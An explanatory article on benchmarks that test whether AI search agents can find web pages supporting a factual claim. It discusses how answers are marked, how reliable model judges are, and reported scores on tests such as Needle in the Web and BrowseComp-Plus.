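# Testing whether AI search agents can find a source for a factual claim

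## The task: given a claim, find a page that supports it

A search agent is a language model that can issue web searches and open pages over several steps before it answers. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give such an agent one or more short factual statements, or claims, and ask for the address of a web page that supports them. Roughly, a page supports a claim if a competent reader of the page would judge that it states or implies the claim. For example, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Needle in the Web*, asked agents to find a single page that mentions three things:

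- "On the CMMD dataset, GPT-5 reached a certain percentage abnormality detection." (CMMD is the Chinese Mammography Database, a collection of breast X-rays, and GPT-5 is a language model from OpenAI.)
- "Performance in mammogram interpretation can vary significantly even among certain people." (Presumably these are people who read mammograms for a living.)
- "Certain models further extend advances in AI for medical imaging."

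Wang and colleagues took three claims from a real article and deliberately made them vague, replacing telling details with phrases such as "a certain percentage" and "certain people". Each reworded claim is a criterion. Many pages fit the second or third criterion alone, but very few fit all three. The agent must return one web address, or the words "No source found" if it cannot find the page. It does not have to fill in the percentage or name the people.

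### The search agent's loop

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes an open-source program that searches only once. A language model turns the user's question into a search query, the program opens the top-ranked result, and the model answers from the text of that page. If the page is the wrong one, the program can't try again. In a search agent, the model uses the results of each search to choose its next step.

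A run on the mammography query generally starts with the model writing one or more search queries. DeepResearcher, one of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, started with three short ones, one per criterion. The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a few lines from the page). The model then picks the pages that look worth opening. A snippet may well contain GPT-5's score on CMMD, which meets one criterion, but it is usually too short to show whether the page also covers differences between readers of mammograms. The agent has to open the page to check that, and a second tool passes the text, or a summary of it, back to the model.

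If the page meets all three criteria, the model can answer with the page's address. If the page meets only one or two, the model can open another result or search again with a better query. It can also stop searching and return "No source found." An answer that reports no source is called an abstention.

In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) ran their agents on ReAct (short for "reason and act"), a common version of this loop in which the model repeatedly produces a thought, takes an action and receives an observation. The agents had two tools, a Google search and a page reader that returned up to 65,536 characters, enough to fit most pages in full. Each agent could take at most 50 actions on a task, but the traces, or records of an agent's searches, page visits and reasoning, typically run to between 5 and 15 turns of the loop.

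The model usually ends a search before the budget runs out. Allabadi and colleagues published pseudocode for an improved agent that shows how. After each round of reading, the model fills in a form with a proposed answer, a confidence rating and a recommendation on whether to continue. The search ends once the model has an answer with a confidence rating other than "low", or once it recommends stopping. If neither happens first, a limit on time or on the number of rounds ends the search. How long the agent looks therefore depends heavily on the model's assessment of its own progress, which can be wrong.

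Current products work in much the same way. In the documentation for its web search tool, OpenAI recommends a reasoning model such as GPT-6.2 Astra for questions that need several sources, because it can refine its searches as it reads. The tool can search the web, open a page and search within a page. By default, OpenAI caps the amount of search text a run can take in, but developers can lift the cap if they expect a long run to hit it.

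### Answering, fact-checking and citing

Agents use the same loop for other tasks, and an agent can do well at one task while failing at another on the same facts. In an invented example, the claim is that the Ostmere ferry carried 182,000 passengers in 2023, but the ferry company's annual report gives the number as 128,000. A local newspaper swapped two digits when reporting the figure, and a travel website copied the newspaper.

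The agent succeeds if it returns the newspaper article or the travel website, because both state the claim. It fails if it returns the annual report, even though the report is the most reliable of the three. It also fails if it answers that no source exists.

Answering a question is a different task from finding a page that supports a claim. An agent asked how many passengers the ferry carried in 2023 would get full marks for answering 128,000, even if it had read only the annual report. BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in April 2025, is a widely used test of question answering. Each of its 1,266 questions describes a person, place or thing by a set of properties, and the agent has to identify it. One describes a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father worked in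 law enforcement for more than thirty years.

The marking compares the agent's short answer with a stored one, so an agent that remembers the series could score without finding a page. The BrowseComp data contain no addresses of supporting pages, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowseComp-Plus*. To find some, they had a language model propose pages and 14 students check them, which took over 400 hours. The 830 questions that survived the check had about six evidence documents each, so the support for an answer was spread over several pages.

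*SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eight web-agent benchmarks, including its own, by the output each requires: short answers, tables, exhaustive lists, sequences of actions, or completed chores. None requires the agent to find a page that supports a given claim.

Fact-checking is a different task, because it means determining whether the claim is true. For the ferry, a good fact-checker would find the annual report and call the claim false, but would have no supporting page to offer. Bosse and colleagues include a fact-checking task, Validate Claim, in which the agent gives the probability that a claim is true and is scored on how close it comes to human analysts' estimate. One of the claims is that Tesla announced a "Model H" car that would run on hydrogen fuel cells, and the task supplies the address of a web page reporting this. An agent looking for a supporting page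 could stop there, but a fact-checker has to work out whether Tesla ever announced such a car. Wang and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their benchmark because, in their view, judging the accuracy of web pages was still very hard for agents.

Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which several agents do the research and a separate agent then adds citations to the report. The citing agent works from a finished text and the pages already collected, whereas an agent that looks for a source starts with a claim and the whole web. If the only page collected on Ostmere is the ferry's timetable, the citing agent may attach it to the sentence about passengers, and the reader gets a link to a page that is on the right topic but has no passenger numbers.

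*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers track the evidence behind agents' output, distinguishes between the presence of a citation, the relevance of the source, support for the claim, contradiction and omitted evidence. It notes that current systems often conflate these conditions. OpenAI's search tool can return every address that the model consulted, in addition to the links in the text. A page's presence on that longer list is even weaker evidence that it supports a particular sentence than a link in the text would be.

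### Two forms of the task

*Needle in the Web* requires the agent to find a page that matches a set of facts. Wang and colleagues had in mind a reader who half remembers an article. In their example, the article is about scientists who recovered proteins from a 24-million-year-old rhino fossil, and the reader recalls only a few vague details, such as that scientists got proteins out of some ancient material. Very few pages match all the details, though many match any one of them.

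Wang and colleagues require all the facts to be on one page, for two reasons. First, facts from separate pages may concern separate things. If one page gives GPT-5's score and another describes how radiologists differ, neither is the article the reader was looking for. Second, web pages contradict each other, so an agent that combined facts from several could easily produce a false answer. They reason that a single page is usually consistent with itself. That seems safe enough for the news stories, encyclopedia entries and paper abstracts among their material, but less safe for something like a long discussion thread.

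*Deep Research Bench* tests the other form, tracing a claim to its original source, in a task called Find Original Source. The agent receives a claim, with its names and numbers left in, and the address of a page that makes it. One claim is that more than 8 in 1,000 users clicked on a phishing link each month in 2024, up 190% on the year before. The agent must find the original source, often a scientific paper or an official dataset, and return its address and the passage that contains the claim. If it cannot, it may report failure, much as in *Needle in the Web*.

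A page that only repeats the claim now counts as a wrong answer, even if it states the claim clearly. In the ferry example, the travel website would pass a test built like *Needle in the Web* but fail this one. The agent would have to trace the claim back at least to the newspaper, where the figure of 182,000 first appeared.

### Uses in checking statements

Bosse and colleagues count chat with web search among the most common uses of AI. Someone who uses it to check a statement needs a page address as well as a verdict, so that they can open the page and see whether the statement is there instead of taking the agent's word for it. Wang and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry when they mark answers, since checking whether a given page meets the criteria is easy even though finding the right page is hard.

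Tracing can also reveal errors that a supporting page doesn't show. A reader who follows the figure of 182,000 passengers from the travel website to the newspaper and then to the annual report will spot the swapped digits. In a related problem, AI research agents sometimes credit numbers to the wrong source in the papers they write. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines such papers and tests automatic ways to catch these errors. A check that only looked for a matching number accepted most of the claims whose source was wrong or missing, so a check also has to confirm that the number appears in the right context.

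A reply of "No source found" is much harder to check than a web address. Sometimes it is correct, since *Deep Research Bench* also includes requests for numbers that no reliable source gives. A reader can spot a wrong address within a minute by opening the page, but can catch a wrong "No source found" only by repeating the search that the agent was supposed to save them. An editor who believes the wrong reply may cut a sentence that was true and well documented.

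## When a page supports a claim, and how answers are marked

A reader who opens a returned page has to decide whether it supports the claim, and whoever marks the benchmark has to do this thousands of times. The decision is easy when the page states the claim outright, but harder when the page only implies it or when two pages disagree on a masked detail (one the test has replaced with vague words).

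### Mentioning a criterion and satisfying a query

Wang and colleagues define support in two steps. Take a page d, and let C(d) be the set of factual claims that a language model extracts from it. The page mentions a criterion t if at least one claim c in that set entails t:

d mentions t if and only if there is a c in C(d) such that c ⇒ t

Here c ⇒ t means that people who read c would typically infer, using only common background knowledge, that t is most likely true. The page satisfies a query if it mentions all three criteria.

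Masking always turns a specific statement into a vaguer one that follows from it. In the mammography query, "On CMMD, GPT-5 reached 32.3% abnormality detection" entails the criterion "On the CMMD dataset, GPT-5 reached a certain percentage abnormality detection", but not the reverse, because the criterion leaves out the percentage.

Read strictly, the definition has a gap: a single claim must entail the criterion, so a page fails if the criterion follows only from two of the page's claims together. For example, a page might say in one sentence that the Ostmere ferry carried 60,000 passengers in the first half of 2023, and in another that it carried 122,000 in the second half. Neither sentence entails that the ferry carried 182,000 passengers that year, though any reader can add the two numbers. The gap probably matters little in practice, because the model judge (a language model that marks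 the answers) reads the text of the page, not a list of extracted claims, and can combine sentences as a person would.

### Where the definition comes from

Wang and colleagues took their idea of entailment from research on when one short text follows from another. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) document an early competition on this problem, which Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised. The field had a standard definition by 2011, when NIST, the US standards agency, credited it to Dagan and colleagues in *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011*. Under that definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

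Support is weaker than logical entailment. A page that says the ferry company sold 182,000 single tickets in 2023 supports the claim that it carried about 182,000 passengers, even though some ticket holders may not have travelled. The reader may also use background knowledge, for example that a single ticket is valid for one trip.

Background knowledge causes trouble when a judge already believes the hypothesis. Most people would accept "Certain models further extend advances in AI for medical imaging" without opening a page. If a judge asks only whether the sentence is likely to be true, almost any page about medical AI will pass. Wang and colleagues guard against this by asking what follows "given the information expressed" in the claim, but the judge still has to set aside its own knowledge.

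*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether a source supports a generated statement. A statement s is "Attributable to Identified Sources" if the system names a passage P and an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The paper's main example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age at the release, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so it is correct to say that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

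Other cases are less clear. Suppose a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a case that judges may struggle with.

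The test also requires that a statement make sense on its own once the reader knows the date. "He was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say who he was or when he was that age. This requirement also matters for finding sources, because the meaning of "The ferry carried 182,000 passengers last year" depends on the current year. Trained annotators who applied the full test to dialogue, summaries and descriptions of tables reached moderate to high agreement.

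### Support, relevance, truth and origin

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the truth of a statement and the quality of its source to other measures. The invented ferry example shows how much support, truth and source quality can differ. The claim is again that the ferry carried 182,000 passengers in 2023, when the real number was 128,000. The last row adds a correction in which the newspaper says it wrongly reported 182,000.

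| Page | On topic | Supports the claim | Gives the true number | Original source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry timetable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company's annual report | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Newspaper article | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Travel website | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Newspaper's later correction | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A program that looks for matching words would wrongly accept the correction as support, because it contains the phrase "182,000 passengers". The correction fails the "according to" test, since according to it the ferry did not carry that many. Word matching can also miss a page that does support an answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how many publications an author has, to which the answer is 7. The author's web page supports that answer if it lists seven publications, even if the digit 7 doesn't appear on it.

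*From Agent Traces to Trust* also distinguishes support from influence. A tool's output can shape an agent's decision without justifying it. If the timetable gave the agent the ferry company's name, and a search for that name led to the newspaper article, the timetable helped the agent find the source, but it contains no information about passenger numbers.

### DeepResearcher's answer to the mammography query

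Wang and colleagues published a trace of DeepResearcher's work on the mammography query, dated 23 September 2025. The agent's first round of searches found the study *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?* (VQA, or visual question answering, means answering questions about images). The snippet gave GPT-5's abnormality detection on CMMD as 32.3%. The results also included an article about the study on a secondary news site, Quantum Zeitgeist.

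DeepResearcher opened the news article and the study's abstract page on arXiv, a repository of research papers. Its browsing tool returned a summary of each page. According to the summaries, both pages gave a result for GPT-5 on CMMD, stated that performance varies significantly even among human experts, and at least implied that such models advance AI for medical imaging. But the CMMD result was 32.3% in the summary of the abstract page and 66.0% in the summary of the news article.

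The agent returned the news article. In its reasoning just before the answer, it checked the three criteria and found them all on that page. It didn't compare the two percentages or explain why it preferred the article to the study. The published trace ends there and doesn't include a mark for the answer.

The 66.0% may well be the tool's mistake rather than the news site's. In the search results, the snippet from the news article gives a range of 32.3% to 66.0% for abnormality detection across the datasets. The snippet from the study gives 32.3% for CMMD, then cuts off just after "66.0%" in a sentence about CBIS-DDSM, another collection of mammograms. Most likely, 66.0% is the CBIS-DDSM result and the summary attached it to the wrong dataset.

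The masked criterion can't reveal any of this. "A certain percentage" follows equally well from 32.3% and 66.0%, and even from the bare range, since a reader can infer that GPT-5 reached some percentage on CMMD. By the definition, the study and the news article meet this criterion equally well, although 32.3% and 66.0% can't both be the CMMD result. Someone who trusted the agent's notes on the news article would think GPT-5 did twice as well on CMMD as the study reports.

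### Four ways to mark an answer

Wang and colleagues use a model to judge each returned page in two stages. A program fetches the page and extracts its main text, and the judge checks whether the text mentions all three criteria. If any is missing, the answer is wrong. If all are present, the judge checks the text for the three original claims, with the masked details restored. A page that also contains these is a "ground-truth match", and a page that meets only the masked criteria is a "criteria match". Both count as correct.

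The original claim about CMMD presumably contained the figure of 32.3%. If so, the news article would be a criteria match at best, unless it gives 32.3% for CMMD somewhere in its text. This way of marking can therefore accept a page with a wrong number, as long as the masked wording covers it. It can also accept a page, such as a long digest of the week's AI news, that meets the three criteria in unrelated passages. It is likely to reject a good page whose text the program can't extract, for instance because the page is behind a paywall or the decisive number is in an image.

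The more lenient grade hardly affected the scores. Six agents from 2024 or 2025 made 3,978 attempts in total, and their published scores imply about 1,142 correct answers. Only seven of those were valid pages other than the expected one. Even if all seven had come from one agent, counting them as wrong would have lowered its score by about one percentage point.

Comparing addresses is simpler. Bosse and colleagues do this in their claim-tracing task, Find Original Source, where an answer is correct if its address is on a list of accepted ones. This needs no model judge, so the same answer always gets the same mark. But the list has to be complete. DeepResearcher's search results contained the mammography study at three addresses (the abstract page, a full-text page on the same site and a copy on ResearchGate). If the list had only the first, the other two would be marked wrong. The task has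 only 11 claims, so one missing address can lower a perfect agent's score by nine percentage points.

Marking answers against a list of addresses can also give credit to an agent that hasn't found the supporting text. The agent has to return both an address and an excerpt, but the published scoring rule uses only the address. An agent that guesses the right page, or remembers it from training, gets full marks even if its excerpt comes from somewhere else. The news article would be marked wrong if the list contained only copies of the study.

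Bosse and colleagues mark answers more strictly in a task called Find Number, where the agent looks for a figure such as the total number of US medical device recalls in a given class. The number must be correct, an excerpt from the page must support it, and the source must be at least as reliable as the one Bosse and colleagues used. An agent that reported 66.0% for CMMD would fail because the number is wrong, whichever page it cited.

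The reliability condition excludes a correct number on an obscure website, even if the website copied it accurately. Language models help judge whether a source is reliable enough, which is often a matter of opinion. For example, a local newspaper that prints the right passenger total may or may not be as reliable as the company's annual report. The rule also depends on the reference being right. If the reference had come from the newspaper in the ferry example, an agent that found the correct total in the annual report would lose the point.

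In BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues mark the search as well as the final answer. Agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and people have labelled the relevant ones for each question. Evidence documents support at least one clue in the question, and gold documents contain the final answer, explicitly or by implication. On average, a question has about six evidence documents, of which about three are gold.

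The annotators had to highlight the text that justified each clue and confirm that the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. On a sample of the labels, annotators agreed over 80% of the time on average. As a further check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled documents for each question, and it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. People reviewed the remaining questions and found that the documents were sufficient for those too.

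Recall is the share of the evidence documents that the agent's searches returned at any point in the run, and citation recall is the share that the agent cited in its answer. In 2025 tests with the best search engine tried, o3 had a recall of 73.24% but a citation recall of 43.83%, and GPT-5 had 78.98% and 61.05%.

An agent can also be better than another at answering questions but worse at citing sources. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B retrieved similar shares of the evidence (50.84% and 52.63%). gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly (42.89% against 36.14%), but Opus 4 cited more of the evidence (36.67% against 29.33%), which makes it the better agent for someone who wants a source to read.

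Recall counts pages that the agent saw but ignored. If the mammography study were the only evidence document, DeepResearcher would have had perfect recall after its first search, but zero citation recall after it returned the news article. Recall also weights all evidence documents equally, even though some are much more useful than others. One question asks for a research publication on breadmaking and mentions that one of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal. That author's staff page is an evidence document because it confirms the job, even though it doesn't mention bread.

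A good document without a label counts as a miss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may contain such documents, since nobody can read 100,000 documents for each of 830 questions. The same problem affects their measure of citation precision, the share of cited documents that have an evidence label. They reported 83.4% for GPT-5 in August 2025, but some of the remaining citations may also have been good.

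They also enlarged the collection to 9.8 million documents, without labelling any of the new ones. The best search engine's share of the evidence in its top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Part of that drop could be an artefact, because useful new documents may have displaced labelled ones. However, the accuracy of an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B also fell, from 10.36% to 7.11%. If most of the new documents in the top results had been good evidence, the agent's accuracy should not have fallen, so most of them were probably distractions.

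### How often model judges agree with people

Wang and colleagues justify their model judge by arguing that pages are easier to check than to find, and by citing earlier work on language models as evaluators. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, studied a task similar to the judge's. They took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators compared each claim with web pages and labelled it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They also saved the page and passage they relied on.

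Niwa and colleagues then gave language models each claim and up to 6,000 characters of the saved page. GPT-5.1 matched the annotators' label for 74.1% of the 1,738 test claims, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 for 74.6%. A program that always answered "supported" would have matched 53%.

People did better on an easier version of the task, in which they read only the decisive passage. Two new annotators labelled 50 of the claims this way, and their labels and the original ones all agreed on 94% of them. The models also improved when they got just the passage. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally, GPT-5.1 rose from 0.701 to 0.770 and Sonnet 5 from 0.718 to 0.753. Some of the models' errors therefore come from failing to find the right lines on the page.

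The figure of about 74% probably understates how well these models would judge support, because a judge of support only has to separate "supported" from everything else. Confusing "refuted" with "not enough information" does no harm. A judge in *Needle in the Web*, however, has to be right about three criteria. If it recognises each criterion that a good page meets 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it accepts a good page 94% of the time. At 90% per criterion, that falls to 73%. If a bad page misses just one criterion, a single error is enough for the judge to accept it.

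Niwa and colleagues also found that extra context can bias a judge. LLM-jp-4, a Japanese open model, labelled 54% of the claims as supported when given the claim, the date and the passage. When it was also given the original question and the full answer the claim came from, the share rose to 93%, despite instructions to judge the claim alone. The two commercial models' labels changed much less. It still seems wise not to show the judge an agent's argument for its answer. Wang and colleagues give their judge only the page and the statements to look for.

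### What judge errors do to a score

Let p be the true share of right answers. If the judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, then:

observed score = p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 30% of the time scores 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%. An agent that is right 10% of the time scores 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%. With these error rates, the judge inflates the score of any agent that is right less than half the time and deflates the score of any agent that is right more than half the time.

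The distortion is worst for weak agents and hard questions. At a true score of 10%, wrong answers make up 4.5 of the 14 points, so almost a third of the answers marked correct are wrong. At a true score of 30%, about a ninth of the answers marked correct are wrong.

False acceptances also reward guessing, because an agent that answers "No source found" gives the judge no page to accept by mistake. Suppose two agents are both right 10% of the time. One returns a wrong page whenever it fails and scores 14%. The other reports no source in half of its failures and scores just under 12%, even though it gives its user fewer bad links.

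The 5% false acceptance rate is only an illustration, and the real rate in *Needle in the Web* was probably much lower. If the judge had often accepted bad pages, many of the accepted answers would have been pages other than the expected one, but only seven were. Even if all seven were mistakes, the rate would be about 0.25% of the roughly 2,840 wrong answers, and still below 1% if only a third of those answers named a page. This count would miss a bad page only if the judge had also wrongly found the original claims on it, which would be a bigger error.

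There is no comparable upper bound on the share of right answers that the judge rejected. When false acceptances are close to zero, the true score is roughly the observed score divided by the share of right answers accepted. DeepResearcher scored 32.88% overall in 2025. If the judge accepted 95% of right answers, the true score was about 35%, and if it accepted 80%, the true score was about 41%. Judge error is more likely to have made the scores in *Needle in the Web* too low than too high.

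Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8 out of 1 across their benchmark's eight tasks, because of subjective marking, possible errors in the benchmark and the use of language models in scoring. They call this a rough sense, not a measurement. Their best agent in May 2025, built on o3, scored 0.51, about 64% of that ceiling.

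## Finding one page from several vague facts

Wang and colleagues generated the queries in *Needle in the Web* automatically from real articles. This let them build a large set quickly and decide in advance how hard each query should be.

### Building the queries

They took articles from seven websites: the computer science section of arXiv, the Open Library of Humanities (a publisher of academic journals), Wikipedia, CNN, the travel publisher Lonely Planet, the music magazine Pitchfork and the photography site PetaPixel. From each site they sampled 30 to 35 articles of moderate length, because a very short article has too few facts for a query and three facts may not be enough to identify a very long one. Research articles are too long, so for arXiv and the Open Library of Humanities they used only the abstract and introduction.

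A language model then extracted the facts in each article as short sentences, the claims. To estimate how central each claim was to its article, Wang and colleagues used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

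similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. Wang and colleagues computed one embedding for the whole article and one for each claim, then ranked the claims by their similarity to the article. A claim that sums up the article should rank near the top, and a passing remark near the bottom. They used the top three claims as the easy query, three from the middle as the medium query, and the bottom three as the hard query.

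Next, a language model masked the names, places and other telling details. Finally, a model compared the masked criteria with the original article, and Wang and colleagues discarded the query if the article didn't support every criterion. This check catches extraction and masking mistakes and makes it likely that every query has at least one right answer, but it doesn't test whether other pages would also be right.

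After further filtering, 222 easy, 229 medium and 212 hard queries remained. Hard arXiv queries were the rarest. The published scores imply there are 24, compared with 33 easy and 33 medium arXiv queries.

### One article at three levels

The mammography query is a medium-difficulty query from the arXiv set, and its target page is almost certainly the study *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?* The table's medium row shortens the query's real criteria. The easy and hard rows illustrate what queries at those levels might look like, based on details about the study in the agents' traces.

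| Level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (illustration) | A certain model did better than its predecessor on several mammography datasets | The model still lagged behind human experts | The improvement is a promising trend for general models that answer questions about mammograms |
| Medium (real, reworded) | GPT-5 detected abnormalities in CMMD at a certain rate | Even certain people differ widely in how well they read mammograms | Certain models bring further progress in medical imaging |
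| Hard (illustration) | A certain model classified calcifications with a certain accuracy | Its specificity was a certain percentage | The questions came from certain clinical records |

An agent with the easy query can search for language models and mammograms, and the study's title will probably stand out in the results. The hard query gives the agent much less to search for, because many medical studies report a specificity (the share of healthy cases that a test correctly clears) and calcifications occur in many parts of the body. The agent has to guess what kind of article would contain all three facts, then open candidates until one fits.

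The real query also shows that the difficulty levels are only approximate. The masking removed the percentage but left in "GPT-5" and "CMMD", and when DeepResearcher searched for those two names, the study was the first result. The other two criteria fit too many pages to narrow the search much. The level reflects how central the facts are to the article, but not how much identifying detail remains after masking, so a hard query that still contains a rare name could be easier to solve than an easy query without one.

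### Scores of the six systems

Wang and colleagues tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity Sonar) with their own search tools, and three open-source agents. The table shows the percentage of queries each answered correctly in 2025.

| System | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 33.2 | 53.6 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 58.6 | 27.1 | 12.3 |
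| DeepResearcher | 32.9 | 57.7 | 27.5 | 12.7 |
| Search-R1 | 30.8 | 50.9 | 30.6 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.2 | 46.4 | 30.1 | 13.2 |
| CognitiveKernel-Pro | 12.4 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 7.5 |

The top five are too close to rank. For a system that gets 33% of 663 queries right, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is

√(0.33 × 0.67 / 663) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. The best and worst of the five differ by 3.0 points, which is 20 queries. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because up to three queries come from the same article and an agent that can't open that article will fail all three.

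Two results are far too large to be due to chance. CognitiveKernel-Pro scored about 18 points below the next system, largely because it often searched pages for the exact wording of the criteria. All six systems also did worse at each step up in difficulty, with GPT-4o falling by 46 points from easy to hard. Ranking claims by embedding similarity is therefore a workable way to control difficulty on average, even if it misjudges individual queries.

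Scores also varied a lot between websites. The next table combines all six systems' attempts, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Website | All queries (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Library of Humanities | 39 | 61 | 38 | 15 |
| Wikipedia | 39 | 68 | 42 | 10 |
| PetaPixel | 34 | 49 | 34 | 17 |
| arXiv | 30 | 44 | 30 | 11 |
| Pitchfork | 24 | 40 | 21 | 12 |
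| CNN | 22 | 41 | 15 | 9 |
| Lonely Planet | 14 | 29 | 7 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that most agents do better on academic sites (in which they include Wikipedia) than on everyday ones. They suggest this is because academic pages are more consistently structured and less cluttered. But the average score was higher on PetaPixel, an everyday site, than on arXiv. Agents also differed widely on arXiv, where Sonar scored 76% on the easy queries and Search-R1 scored 15%.

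The published figures for Pitchfork and PetaPixel also seem to contain a mistake. The percentages imply different numbers of queries per level for the commercial systems and the open-source agents, but swapping the two sites' rows for one of the groups makes the numbers match. If the mistake is in the commercial systems' rows, Pitchfork would be at about 33% and PetaPixel at about 24%. Either way, one of the two everyday sites has a higher percentage than arXiv.

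Clutter may be part of the reason for Lonely Planet's low scores, but I suspect that masking matters more.

 Travel articles are mostly about named places, and once the names become "somewhere", the remaining facts fit a great many other travel articles.

Individual scores in the published results are even less reliable, because each is based on only 24 to 35 queries. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19% on hard Lonely Planet queries and 11% on medium ones, but this means it answered six hard queries and four medium ones correctly.

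### Human experts

Wang and colleagues also gave 84 of the queries to human experts, with a limit of 15 minutes per query. The sample was balanced across websites and levels, so each level had 28 queries.

| Level | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 of 28 (86%) | 5 min 27 s |
| Medium | 22 of 28 (79%) | 5 min 29 s |
| Hard | 22 of 28 (79%) | 6 min 41 s |

With so few queries, each percentage is uncertain. A result of 22 out of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 90%. Even 60% would be more than four times the best system's score on hard queries, so the gap between experts and these systems is real. It is less clear whether people find the hard queries harder, since the experts' drop from easy to hard is only two queries.

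Experts solved 79% of the hard queries, so the agents' failures can't be explained by most of these queries being too vague to solve. Some of the 16 queries that experts failed across all levels may still be unsolvable, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%.

Extra searching alone didn't do much to close the gap between the agents of 2025 and the experts, who spent more than five minutes on a typical query. The commercial systems usually made only one or two searches, but the open-source agents often made more than five and scored no better.

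### Newer models and later tests

Stronger systems than these six were available when the benchmark came out in December 2025. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Chen and colleagues had tested GPT-5 as a search agent in August 2025. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published scores for newer models on *Needle in the Web*.

Newer models would probably do much better, at least on the easy queries. Xiong, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoResearchBench* that scores on BrowseComp can now exceed 80%. A new run would be hard to compare with the old one, though, because the queries are fixed while the web changes. Some target pages may have moved or disappeared, and the same facts may now appear on other sites.

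*AutoResearchBench* is the closest later test. In its Deep Research task, an agent has to identify one paper among more than three million from arXiv. Annotators read each target paper in full and picked out minor details, avoiding its main claims and dataset names. They then reworded the details to make keyword searches less useful. The questions therefore resemble the hard level of *Needle in the Web*. One question describes a paper by a reference shape with sides one unit long, a share of variance of about a third, and an earlier preprint by one of the authors.

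In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.39% on this task, Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.93% and GPT-5.4 7.44%. OpenAI's Deep Research did better, answering 11 of a sample of 50 questions correctly. For one question in ten, the correct answer is that no paper matches. An agent that always gave that answer would score 10% on the full set, more than any of the three models.

Scores also depend on the search tool. When Xiong and colleagues replaced their academic search tool with an ordinary web search, the average score of four models fell from 5.42% to 3.97%. They say this is because the clues often don't appear in titles, abstracts or other text available to a web search engine.

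Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, tested a newer model, gpt-5.6-luna, on the 540 questions that have a matching paper. It scored 24.6% with short keyword searches. Their setup was more favourable, because half of the 7,703 papers searchable in full text were targets from the benchmark. The target appeared in the search results for 88% of the questions, so most failures came after the search engine had listed it. When the clues are minor facts, recognising the right result seems to be at least as hard as getting it listed.

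Two other tests from 2026 are less similar to this task. *AgentWebBench* (2026) requires a ranked list of documents, but uses 354 ordinary search queries and a stored collection of pages. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) compares agents with experts at finding a video clip from a written description. Each of three agent runs solved 9 of 11 tasks, and on eight of those at least one run was faster than the fastest expert. However, the agents made 59 wrong submissions, while the experts made 10. *Needle in the Web* accepts only one answer per query, so an agent that relies on repeated guesses would do worse there.

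### Does each query have only one answer?

Wang and colleagues don't guarantee that each query has a single answer, but they argue that few have more than one. Their evidence is that only 7 of the 3,978 attempts found a valid page other than the expected one.

It is more informative to compare the alternative pages with the roughly 1,140 correct answers, of which they made up only 0.6%. If a query had a second valid page that was as easy to find as the target, about half of the correct answers to that query should be the second page. Such queries must therefore have been rare among those the agents solved, at around 1% or 2%.

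The evidence is weaker for hard queries, which produced only 147 correct answers. If all seven alternatives came from hard queries, they would make up about 5% of those answers, and perhaps one in ten of the solved hard queries would have an alternative that is just as easy to find.

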